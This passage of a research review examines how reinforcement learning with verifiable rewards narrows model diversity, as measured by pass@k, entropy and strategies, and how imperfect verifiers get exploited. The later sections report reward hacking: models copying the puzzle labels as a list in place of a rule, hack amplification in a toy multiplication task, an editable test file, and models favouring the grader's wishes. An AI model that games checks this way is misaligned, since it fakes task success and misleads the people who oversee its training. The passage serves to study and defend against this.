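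A problem solved once in eight rollouts may have a true success rate much lower than 1/8. Yuan and colleagues accounted for this by averaging over the success rates compatible with each result, initially assuming that all rates were equally likely. With this correction, about 97% of the potential benefit to pass@256 was in problems with no success in eight rollouts, and nearly all the rest was in problems with exactly one, so the argument still holds.

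They tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 competition problems, with no KL penalty. Over the run, the share of problems with seven or eight passing rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but first-try accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at around 72%. On two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, average first-try accuracy (pass@1) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% over the same 15 epochs, while the average share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

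GRPO avoids part of this waste because a group whose eight rollouts all pass contributes nothing to the update. In the same setting, however, it still lowered pass@256 on MATH-500 from 96.2% to 93.0% while raising pass@1 from 64.5% to 77.5%.

### New abilities, and how firm the evidence is

A drop in pass@256 could hide new abilities, so Yuan and colleagues tracked individual problems on three benchmarks not used in training. The base model failed all 256 tries on 265 of the 976 problems. After two epochs, the policy solved 70 of these at least once, but by epoch 20 it could still solve only 38. By then it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

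These gains are less certain than the losses. One correct answer in 256 tries, on a problem that had none before, may be luck alone. About five correct answers are unlikely to be luck, but only three of the 70 newly solved problems reached that number. The base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

The researchers then trained only on problems whose eight rollouts had all failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on both of the harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, with larger drops at higher success rates. This is good evidence that the decline comes from which problems drive the updates, although each method was run only once.

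This result is weaker evidence that the model learned to reason in new ways. Ordinary GRPO would ignore a group of eight failures. Here each failure received −1, so training made the sampled wrong answers less likely and everything else the model might write more likely. Training never reinforced a correct solution. The model may have solved more problems because its tries became more varied. It could also have solved many of the problems before training, given enough tries. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries still has an 87% chance of failing eight times in a row.

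Longer training gives stronger evidence of new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. The trained model succeeded on some logic puzzles where the starting model failed however often they sampled it. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks, where the starting model was already strong, performance at large k fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

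Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose families of programming problems on which the starting model had no measurable success even over many samples. A reward for passing all the tests would have been zero for every rollout, so they first rewarded the share of tests passed. Success stayed near zero for a long stretch and then rose abruptly. Yue and colleagues' finding therefore holds for many standard mathematics runs but does not establish a general limit on reinforcement learning. It depends on the tasks, the length of training, and whether partly successful attempts receive any reward.

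All of these experiments used small open models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) and problems with known answers, so they provide little evidence about how far the largest systems can go. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had that month disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The result doesn't show which part of the model's training mattered, but it makes it hard to treat the pass@k curves of small models as a limit on what AI can discover.

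### Entropy falls as accuracy rises

Generating 256 answers to each problem takes a lot of compute, so developers usually track *entropy* during training. Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, and if they have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. In many RLVR runs, average token entropy drops towards zero early in training, which researchers call *entropy collapse*.

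Cui, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a regular relationship between this drop and the gain in accuracy. Over eleven open models, performance R on held-out problems closely followed

R = −a·e^H + b

where H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Performance rises as entropy falls, and when entropy reaches zero it can rise no further than b − a. By this formula, a policy whose entropy has gone from 0.5 to 0.1 has already made 84% of the gain available between 0.5 and zero. In their runs, the first third of training accounted for more than 90% of both the lost entropy and the gained performance. On this account, a policy trades its uncertainty for accuracy and stops improving when the uncertainty runs out.

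The same researchers derived how a single update changes entropy. If z is the score that the model gives each token before turning scores into probabilities, and π is the resulting probability, then for a small update

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

The covariance is positive when the update mostly raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. In the two-token example, raising the more likely token's score by 0.5 lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.24, and raising the rarer token's score by the same amount increases it to 0.43. Yu and colleagues later checked the formula on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints, and it correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change for 42 of them.

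Cui and colleagues found that a small minority of tokens caused most of the drop in entropy. They proposed leaving some of those tokens out of the update (Clip-Cov) or applying a KL penalty to them alone (KL-Cov). Compared with GRPO, these methods raised average accuracy by about 2 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 6 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

The law describes how performance changes as one model loses entropy, so it does not show that a method that preserves more entropy produces a better model. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on the same 8,000 problems and found no stable relationship between entropy and accuracy. They also had a model group the valid solutions by mathematical strategy and checked the groupings against human judgements. From these groupings, they calculated what fraction of the base model's effective number of strategies remained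 after training. The table gives their results on MATH-500 for a 7-billion-parameter model, omitting Clip-Cov because its run failed.

| Method | Accuracy on one try | Pass@64 | Strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO (looser clipping, among other changes) | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO (weights updates by entropy) | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
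| GTPO (limits how much entropy can grow) | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Under GTPO, entropy fell almost to zero early in training. First-try accuracy was still close to GRPO's, but pass@64 was the lowest in the table. The five trained models rank the same by strategies retained as by pass@64, which is consistent with lost strategies causing the decline at large k. But five models with one run each are too few to establish this, and most of the losses were modest.

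Yu and colleagues also explain why entropy is a poor guide. Average entropy can drop simply because the model fails less often. In all twelve trained models they examined, failed solutions had higher token entropy than successful ones, and for ten of them the difference held with reasonable confidence when they compared solutions to the same problems.

### When accuracy crashes

The losses described so far are gradual and leave first-try accuracy intact. In the crashes that Huang and colleagues reported, first-try accuracy collapsed too. Their five training recipes were GRPO alone, its variants DAPO and GSPO, and GRPO with each of two penalties for moving away from the reference model.

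Huang and colleagues explain the crash through strategies, which they define by how solutions interact during training. An update that makes one solution more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if they reinforce each other, meaning that training on either makes the other more likely, and if they respond in nearly the same way to updates on every other solution. A strategy roughly matches what a person would call a method, even though the definition doesn't refer to mathematics. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted correct MATH-500 solutions by method, pairs that shared a method reinforced each other much more than pairs that did not.

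Two theorems underlie the argument that training must eventually undermine accuracy. The first is that if accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, then after an initial period training will, with high probability, put nearly all the policy's probability for a problem on one strategy. The second is that a given accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies, counted over all the test problems, and that this minimum grows with accuracy.

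Some of the assumptions fit their experiments well. The first theorem needs long solutions, and the inverse of the learning rate must be much larger than the solution length but much smaller than its cube. Both conditions hold with a learning rate of one in a million and solutions of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. The theorem also assumes that the model samples new rollouts after every update, which was true of their runs but is not true of many others. Yuan and colleagues' batch sizes, for example, imply eight updates for each round of sampling. The theorem describes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step.

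The second theorem requires that solutions to one problem rarely end in the correct answer to another. Competition problems with numerical answers come close to meeting this condition. The science benchmark GPQA does not, because it offers four choices per question. Huang and colleagues name it as an exception, where losing strategies need not lead to a crash.

A harder problem is that the two theorems don't clearly conflict at the accuracies these models reached. With constants included, the minimum number of strategies is less than 2 × N^(accuracy), where N is the number of problems. GRPO brought Qwen3-4B to 43.3% on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, which puts the minimum below nine strategies in total. A policy that lost every alternative method and kept exactly one strategy per problem would still have 30, enough to satisfy the bound. Huang and colleagues also argue that losing all but one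 strategy removes more entropy than the policy can lose at this stage of training. But that limit comes from an estimate that the policy barely changes over those steps, while under the first theorem nearly all of its probability moves.

The experimental evidence is more persuasive than the proof. Huang and colleagues measure the similarity of the rollouts' gradients with an index that is 1 when the gradients are unrelated and 16 when all 16 are identical. The index rose sharply around the crashes and stayed low in runs that remained stable. They set the alarm threshold at 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal level for untrained models. In their GRPO example, the index crossed that threshold early in training, well before accuracy fell, so the alarm can be used to detect that a run has become less varied but not to predict when it will fail.

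A model can crash while it still has most of its strategies. When Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its solutions had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every rollout failed, most updates gave the model no information that could help it recover. At the last checkpoint before the crash, the model had retained 93.5% of its strategies, more than the GRPO model that never crashed. Losing strategies may cause some crashes, but it doesn't always lead to one, since the MathIR run with replay reached good accuracy with essentially one solution per problem.

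### Why a fixed penalty gives way

In the puzzles, every correct answer earned the same reward, so the best policy under a KL penalty left the relative odds of the correct answers unchanged. Huang and colleagues define a strategy to include failed attempts as well as correct ones, so one strategy can earn more on average than another. For example, algebra might give the right answer 80% of the time and counting 60%, a gap of 0.2 in average reward.

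Their third theorem says that a large enough gap overwhelms any fixed penalty. Let ν be the best strategy's share in the reference model, Δ its lead in average reward over the runner-up, and β the penalty's coefficient. Under the usual KL penalty, the best strategy's share in the optimal policy is at least

ν / (ν + (1 − ν)·e^(−Δ/β))

If algebra starts with a 10% share, its share reaches 99% when Δ is 6.8 times β. At DeepSeek's β of 0.001, a difference of 0.7 percentage points in success rate is enough. With a β of 0.1, the share would stay below 99% until the difference reached 68 percentage points, but the larger β would also hold back the changes that improve accuracy.

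Other divergences preserve diversity for longer. The usual penalty averages over what the current policy writes, so a strategy the policy has stopped using hardly affects the penalty. *Forward KL* averages over what the reference model writes instead. Suppose the reference model splits its solutions evenly between two strategies. If the policy moves to a 99–1 split, the usual penalty is 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61. At 99.99–0.01, the usual penalty has barely grown, to 0.69, but forward KL has reached 3.9 and keeps rising as the rarer strategy disappears. By the theorem's bounds, a strategy that starts at 10% is certain to exceed 99% only once its lead reaches 90 times β under forward KL, or 69 times β under *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares both models with their average.

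The advantage was small in practice. With Qwen3-4B, adding a Jensen–Shannon penalty to GRPO raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 40.0% to 43.3% and lowered it on AIME 2026 from 43.3% to 40.0%, a change of one problem on each 30-problem exam.

Long Li and colleagues had more success by applying such divergences selectively in *The Choice of Divergence* (ICLR 2026). For problems that the starting model already solved nearly every time, they train the policy on solutions sampled from that model. On harder problems, the policy trains for reward without a divergence penalty. They report gains in pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. Like mode replay, the method keeps training the policy on solutions it might otherwise forget, but it doesn't need a verifier that can identify them.

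### Changing which updates count

Looser clipping lets the probability of a single token grow more between rounds of sampling. GRPO typically limits this growth to 20%, so a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%, while a token at 90% never meets the limit because 20% growth would take it past 100%. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit to 28%, which gives rare tokens slightly more room. The change slowed the fall in entropy and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%, but there is little sign that it preserves the range of solution methods. In Yu and colleagues' runs, the full DAPO recipe retained fewer strategies than GRPO at both model sizes and had lower pass@64. Huang and colleagues saw DAPO runs crash too.

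Another approach trains directly for pass@k. Compared with ordinary training, this multiplies the update for each problem by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

where p is the success rate. For k = 8, a problem that the model solves half the time gets a weight of 0.06 and one that it solves 5% of the time gets 5.6, so training concentrates on hard problems. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, found that larger values of k let a model solve more and harder problems, and that lowering k during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

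The multiplier is the same for every solution to a problem, so the likelier correct solution still gains probability relative to the others, though training updates for that problem shrink sooner. When every sampled solution fails, the model still has no success to learn from. Yang Yu (2025) argues that pass@k works better as a diagnostic for poor exploration than as a training objective.

Yuan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, goes further and drops well-solved problems altogether. In its standard setting it ignores any problem with at least four successes in eight rollouts. Of the remaining weight, two thirds goes to problems with no success. They built it on an existing method that gives correct solutions only 30% of their usual weight, so that training relies more on discouraging wrong answers. They also tried two simpler changes to that method:

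| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| Existing method, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

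Gating recovered all of the lost pass@256 but lowered pass@1 by 1 to 2 points. Stopping early recovered much of the loss on OlympiadBench and about half on MinervaMath, and it saves computing power without adding complexity. Gating did best on AIME 2025, where pass@256 rose from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, but that exam has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems in a single run. With only one attempt per problem, plain GRPO remained slightly better on most of these benchmarks.

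Unlike these methods, Mesh Learning, the remedy Huang and colleagues propose, explicitly prompts the policy for different solutions. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes four short descriptions of possible solution methods for each problem, without any calculations. The policy then produces a separate group of rollouts for each description, so a method it would rarely try on its own still appears in training. A second term in the objective compares how much the correct solutions under each method have gained in probability since training began. It holds back methods that have gained more than the others and pushes up those that have gained less. The term has no effect if all four gain equally, so it does not stop the policy from improving. After training, the policy suggests a method for itself.

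Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% accuracy on AIME 2026 with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the best alternatives. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 13.3% and 10.0%. On MATH-500, the improvements were only 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The descriptions did little on their own. Adding them to GRPO left Qwen3-4B at 43.3% on AIME 2026, and adding them to some other recipes lowered accuracy. The balancing term therefore seems to matter most.

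With 128 samples per problem, Mesh Learning also led the other methods by about 30 points on both AIME exams for Qwen3-4B and by about 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Those comparisons are with other trained models, so they don't show how much of the lead comes from variety the base model already had.

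## Checkers with known gaps in rule-finding and multiplication

The verifiers for the puzzles and competition problems rarely accepted a wrong answer, so the models had little opportunity to cheat. Many other verifiers have gaps. When researchers know exactly where a gap is, they can measure how often a model exploits it and whether training makes this more common.

### A list that passes for a rule

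Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested models on 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels the trains eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short rule that explains the labels. In a small example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. The intended rule is that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. In the puzzles' programming notation, this is

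`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

There are many equivalent ways to write the same rule, so the verifier doesn't compare the text with a stored answer. It runs the rule and checks whether every train gets the right label. A model can therefore pass by copying the labels from the question:

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

This list labels both trains correctly but is no help with a third train, whatever the colour of its cars.

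Helff and colleagues expose such lists by renaming the objects, a method they call *isomorphic perturbation testing*. In the example, train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the cars are renamed too, but the colours and labels stay the same. The researchers then run the model's original answer on the renamed puzzle. The rule still works because t1 has a red car, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes with the old names but fails with the new ones.

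The test needs only the final answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden. It also catches lists disguised as rules, such as a GPT-5 answer that had the form of a general rule but whose conditions named individual cars one after another. Renaming cannot catch every answer that fails to generalise, though. A long rule that identified each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and other attributes would still pass after renaming.

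### Which models used the shortcut

The table shows some of the results. The last column counts only answers that passed under both sets of names.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Solved in the hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 84 | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 368 | 3% |
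| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 13 | 2% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral 3, 14 billion parameters | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |

None of the eight models without RLVR produced a shortcut, even though most of them solved very few of the hard puzzles. Across all models, 40 shortcuts came from the ten easier levels and 458 from the ten harder ones. GPT-5-nano produced nearly three quarters of the total, so these sums mostly describe one small model. GPT-5-mini shows the same pattern, however. At high effort, 70% of its shortcuts came from the hardest quarter of the puzzles.

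GPT-5-mini produced more shortcuts as its reasoning effort rose, and Helff and colleagues suggest that models may spend the extra reasoning on finding them. But GPT-5-mini also solved about 250 more puzzles properly at high effort than at low effort, so most of the benefit of longer reasoning came from proper solutions. The model seems to have used lists mainly when it could not find a rule.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of RLVR, because the model families also differ in size, data and other training, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The Ministral models wrote valid notation only about half the time, so they had fewer chances to pass, with or without a shortcut. RLVR does not always lead to shortcuts, since the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models had RLVR and produced none. Olmo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, produced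 13. That is the closest comparison in the table, but it rests on a small number of shortcuts.

All the results come from one benchmark and from models that are no longer the newest. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward-hacking rate of only 0.8% on 25 AI-agent scenarios designed by the security startup Gray Swan. Those scenarios do not test rule-finding, so it is unclear whether the newest models would still submit lists.

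A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which had not yet had RLVR, on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The runs differed only in the verifier, which used the original names for one copy and the changed names for the other. For the copy rewarded under the original names, scores under both sets of names rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score under the changed names levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. The other copy showed almost no gap throughout. There was only one run of each kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

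### Whether training creates errors or inherits them

In that run, training greatly increased the use of a shortcut that was rare at the start. At the optimum, however, the odds of an accepted error relative to a correct answer should be the same as in the base model, as with the puzzles, because both earn the same reward.

Experiments with random errors also suggest that imperfect verifiers do little harm. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, with each error independent of the others. A correct answer then receives 0.7 more reward than a wrong one on average, compared with 1 more under a perfect verifier, so the model still learns to favour correct answers, but more slowly. The difference between the two acceptance rates, here 0.7, is the verifier's *Youden index*. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li and colleagues) cites a theoretical study by Rad and others, which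 concludes that noise changes the speed of training but not its end result as long as the index is positive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites experiments by Plesner and others in which randomly flipping up to 15% of the verdicts did little harm.

The gaps in real verifiers are usually systematic. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so that program always gets the same reward as a correct one, and more samples do not average the error away. Zhang tested the effect of such errors in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before the data existed.

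The tasks were short Python exercises from the public MBPP dataset, which has about three tests per task. One set of runs rewarded programs for passing these tests, and the other rewarded them for passing a separate set of about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Both sets of runs used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, 250 training tasks and five random seeds, and ran GRPO for 400 steps with no KL penalty.

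The stricter tests made almost no difference to the models' performance on new tasks. Models trained with them scored 0.2 percentage points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. Reward during training was about 8 points higher with the weak tests, so it overstated progress, but it did no visible damage to the model.

The errors did not spread during training either. Of the programs that earned a reward from the weak tests, 14.5% failed the stricter ones in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last quarter. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that failed the stricter tests and found real bugs in just under half. Many of the others failed because of faulty extra tests or time limits. The lack of growth is somewhat surprising. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so false positives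 received all of the positive advantage in those groups.

Zhang also sampled untrained models on the tasks where errors kept recurring. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the same wrong output appeared among the untrained models' false positives at least as often as among the trained models'. This suggests that the weak tests let existing mistakes through and that training did not teach new ones. This analysis was exploratory, unlike the main comparison. Results were similar for models from two other families, and extending training to 800 steps showed no growth either, but all the models were small.

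Other studies found amplification. Li et al. and Zhang both describe work by Egashira et al., who planted systematic errors in the verifier for arithmetic tasks. Whether training slowed, stalled or collapsed depended more on the pattern of the errors than on their overall rate. Li et al. also cite Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task with an editable test file, where reinforcement learning amplified a hack that a tiny amount of contaminated training data had introduced.

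### When many prompts accept the same wrong answer

These studies used different models, tasks and kinds of error, so it is hard to tell what made their results differ. Li and colleagues built a setting small enough to vary one factor at a time. Each of their 64 prompts asks for the product of two numbers from 2 to 9, and the possible answers are the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The policy is a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, so the researchers could calculate the probability of every answer to every prompt at each step.

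For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. For 7 × 8, it might accept 56 and 11. In one version of the experiment, it accepts 11 for all 64 prompts. In another, it accepts a different wrong answer for each prompt. The verifier makes one error per prompt in both versions, so counting its errors gives the same false-positive rate.

Before reinforcement learning, supervised training gave the model 44% accuracy and a small tendency to produce the wrong answers that the checker accepted. The *hack fraction*, the chance that an accepted answer is the wrong one, averaged over the prompts, started at 0.128. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each prompt, reinforcement learning lowered the hack fraction to 0.025 and raised accuracy to 97%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all the prompts, the hack fraction rose to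 0.160 and accuracy reached 84%.

With one wrong answer accepted everywhere, the ten runs varied widely around their average, ending with hack fractions between 0.02 and 0.56. The median of 0.11 was slightly below the starting level. In this first comparison, sharing the wrong answer clearly removed most of the improvement, but it did not reliably make hacking worse than before training.

The difference arises because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update that makes 11 more likely as the answer to 7 × 8 usually makes it somewhat more likely for 3 × 4 as well. Suppose the model passes half the time on every prompt. The reward for 11 is then 0.5 above average where the checker accepts it, so training raises its probability, and 0.5 below average where the checker rejects it, so training lowers it. If the checker accepts 11 on only one of the 64 prompts, training pushes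 its probability up on that prompt and down on the other 63. If the checker accepts 11 on every prompt, training pushes its probability up on all 64.

For the simplest case, where the model treats all prompts alike, Li and colleagues derive how fast a wrong answer h gains on the correct answer through these shared updates. To a first approximation, the rate is proportional to

π(h) × (u − V)

where π(h) is the model's probability of giving the wrong answer, u is the share of prompts that accept it, and V is the pass rate. If three quarters of the prompts accept the wrong answer, it gains ground while the pass rate is 50% and loses ground once the pass rate exceeds 75%. The verifier's overall false-positive rate does not appear in the formula. Correct answers get little help or harm from other prompts, because most prompts have different correct answers.

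In a real network, one prompt's effect on another is proportional to how often the model gives the wrong answer on the first prompt and how strongly the two prompts' updates interact. In the main experiment, supervised training had taught the model to give each wrong answer mainly on prompts where the checker accepted it. When the checker accepted an answer on a quarter of the prompts, those prompts therefore held 68% of the model's total probability for that answer. When the starting model instead gave the wrong answer about equally often on all prompts, training reduced hacking at every share of accepting prompts below 100%, because each prompt where the checker rejected the answer had a substantial effect.

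A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, so no update could affect another prompt. With separate copies, the hack fraction hardly depended on how many prompts shared the wrong answer. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 prompts, the copies kept 96% accuracy.

### Why the learning rate changes the result

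At every learning rate where training was stable, the hack fraction rose with the number of prompts sharing the error, but the learning rate determined whether hacking ended above or below where it started. When all the prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the average hack fraction rose by 0.03 at a learning rate of 0.001 and by 0.60 at 0.003. At higher rates, hacking increased even when only one prompt accepted each wrong answer, and accuracy collapsed.

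This happens because the odds change through training within each prompt as well as through updates from other prompts. Ordinary training on a single prompt favours whichever accepted answer is already more likely, as it did with the colourings in the graph puzzle. In a control policy with separate parameters for each prompt, where no prompt could influence another, larger steps still shifted the hack fraction in the same direction. The learning rate therefore mainly moves the whole curve up or down through changes within each prompt, while sharing parameters across prompts makes the curve slope upwards.

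A developer who sees only the reward would have trouble choosing a safe learning rate. When the checker accepted the wrong answer on every prompt, three learning rates reached nearly the same maximum reward, even though two of them changed hacking by 0.03 and 0.60. Li and colleagues reported the smaller of these two rates in their main results because it was the smallest of the three. With GRPO and groups of eight rollouts, hacking rose by 0.66 on average, so amplification is not limited to one optimiser.

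A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem. It held the policy close to the starting model's mixture of accepted answers, which also prevented training from removing errors that the checker accepted on only one prompt. In that case, a coefficient of 0.3 lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

### Two repairs that remove the same number of errors

Li and colleagues next had the verifier accept two wrong answers for every prompt, one shared by all 64 prompts and one specific to that prompt. They then compared two repairs, one that removed the shared answer and one that removed all the specific answers. Each repair eliminated 64 false positives, so the two would score the same in an audit that only counted errors.

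At the lower learning rate, accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared answer and 90.9% after removing the specific answers. At the higher rate, removing the shared answer led to accuracy that was 38 points higher on average (interval 22 to 55), and it did better in nine of the ten runs. The reward stayed above 97% of its maximum with either repair. A gap of about 6 points also appeared in the control with separate parameters, because the starting model gave one kind of wrong answer more often than the other. That effect could explain nearly the whole gap at the lower learning rate, but at the higher rate it leaves about 32 points that could be due to shared parameters.

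Li and colleagues' experiment may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Each weak test suite in Zhang's experiment accepted errors specific to its own task, while an edited test file can make almost any wrong program pass. Listing the labels in the train puzzles also works on every task, though the list differs each time. But Li and colleagues did not test language models, and they planted the errors themselves. Their formula also does not fully explain Zhang's results. Under the formula, errors specific to one task should have become less common during training, but Zhang found that their share stayed about the same.

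Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a more general condition for amplification. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and let G, H and N stand for correct, accepted but wrong, and rejected answers. For each group, let s be the direction in parameter space that most increases the logarithm of that group's probability. Then q grows whenever

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

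The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so hacking can reinforce itself. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. In the train puzzles, for example, learning to write valid notation might help lists more than rules. If the first term is negative and outweighs the second, the share of errors falls. The condition describes one moment in training, so the share can fall for a while and then grow.

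### Habits that pay in many environments

A general habit can earn rewards on many tasks, like a wrong answer that passes on every prompt. For example, a model might learn to work out what the grader rewards before it looks at the task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such habits more common.

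*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to split the change in a trait's average level into selection, which depends on how the trait correlates with success, and transmission, which covers changes to the trait itself as it is passed on. In one experiment, the researchers tracked features of a model's internal activity over 20 GRPO steps on grade-school mathematics. They measured the features at layer 12 and trained only later layers, so a given text always produced the same features. Any change in a feature's average therefore came from changes in what the model wrote. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, though the size of the change varied.

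A toy model in *Physics of RL* illustrates why variety in training might matter. It sorts every rollout by whether the model reasons about how to get a high reward. If p is the probability of such reasoning, the expected reward in one environment is

p × (average reward with it) + (1 − p) × (average reward without it)

In the simplest case, skills specific to one environment do not help in any other, while the habit of reasoning about reward carries over to all of them. Each new environment then reinforces the habit further, but the specific skills must be learned from scratch. If the habit helps at first, training in enough environments can make it dominant even if it starts out very rare, though a rarer habit needs more environments. This is similar to the multiplication result, with environments in place of prompts. The conclusion depends on assumptions about how well each trait transfers,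 and so far only simulations support it.

Evidence from trained models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) examined four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers taught each checkpoint that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers favored another. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, but did not find it. The two training runs differ in too many ways to tell whether variety in training explains the different results.

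### Testing the verifier before training

Developers cannot use the training record alone to identify wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with the same verifier but different correct answers. If the verifier accepts both 56 and 11, it returns the same rewards whether 11 is an error or a second correct answer. The model then learns the same things and produces the same records in both cases, so more logging cannot reveal whether 11 is wrong.

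Moya and colleagues independently check some of the accepted answers during training and use the results to push the policy away from errors without making correct answers less likely. In their language-model experiment, correctness had been falling while the verifier's reward rose, and this correction reversed the fall. The method depends on a reliable source of correctness labels, which may be expensive for the tasks where people most need an automatic check.

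Testing the verifier before training takes fewer resources. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts *fuzzing*, a software-testing method that feeds a program many awkward inputs to find bugs. A generator writes answers known to be right or wrong. The wrong ones include an answer with two contradictory results and a program that prints the expected output without computing it. A lenient verifier and a strict one then judge the same answers. Any wrong answer that only the lenient verifier accepts points to a specific gap in that verifier.

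Ray wrote lenient verifiers with common mistakes and measured how much each repair helped. The mathematics verifier, which accepted an answer if the first number in it was correct, passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. The code verifier passed 55 of 100 wrong programs when it accepted printed output as proof, 26 when it checked the values the functions returned, and none after Ray added hidden tests. Because Ray added the bugs deliberately, these rates show which repairs work but not how common the bugs are.

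Ray also tried existing tools. Math-verify, an open-source checker for mathematics answers, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not in the required final-answer format, so whether this is a bug depends on the task. A stricter checker rejected all 60 and still accepted every correct answer, but it could read fewer formats. A third tool, which checks structured data, rejected all 80 wrong answers it received, but only because it failed to read any of them.

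The lenient verifiers could be exploited with very little searching. A program that chose from a fixed set of answer templates found a false positive in the mathematics verifier within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in every trial. Ray did not train a language model, so these results show only that simple feedback is enough for a program to find such gaps when its templates already include the exploits.

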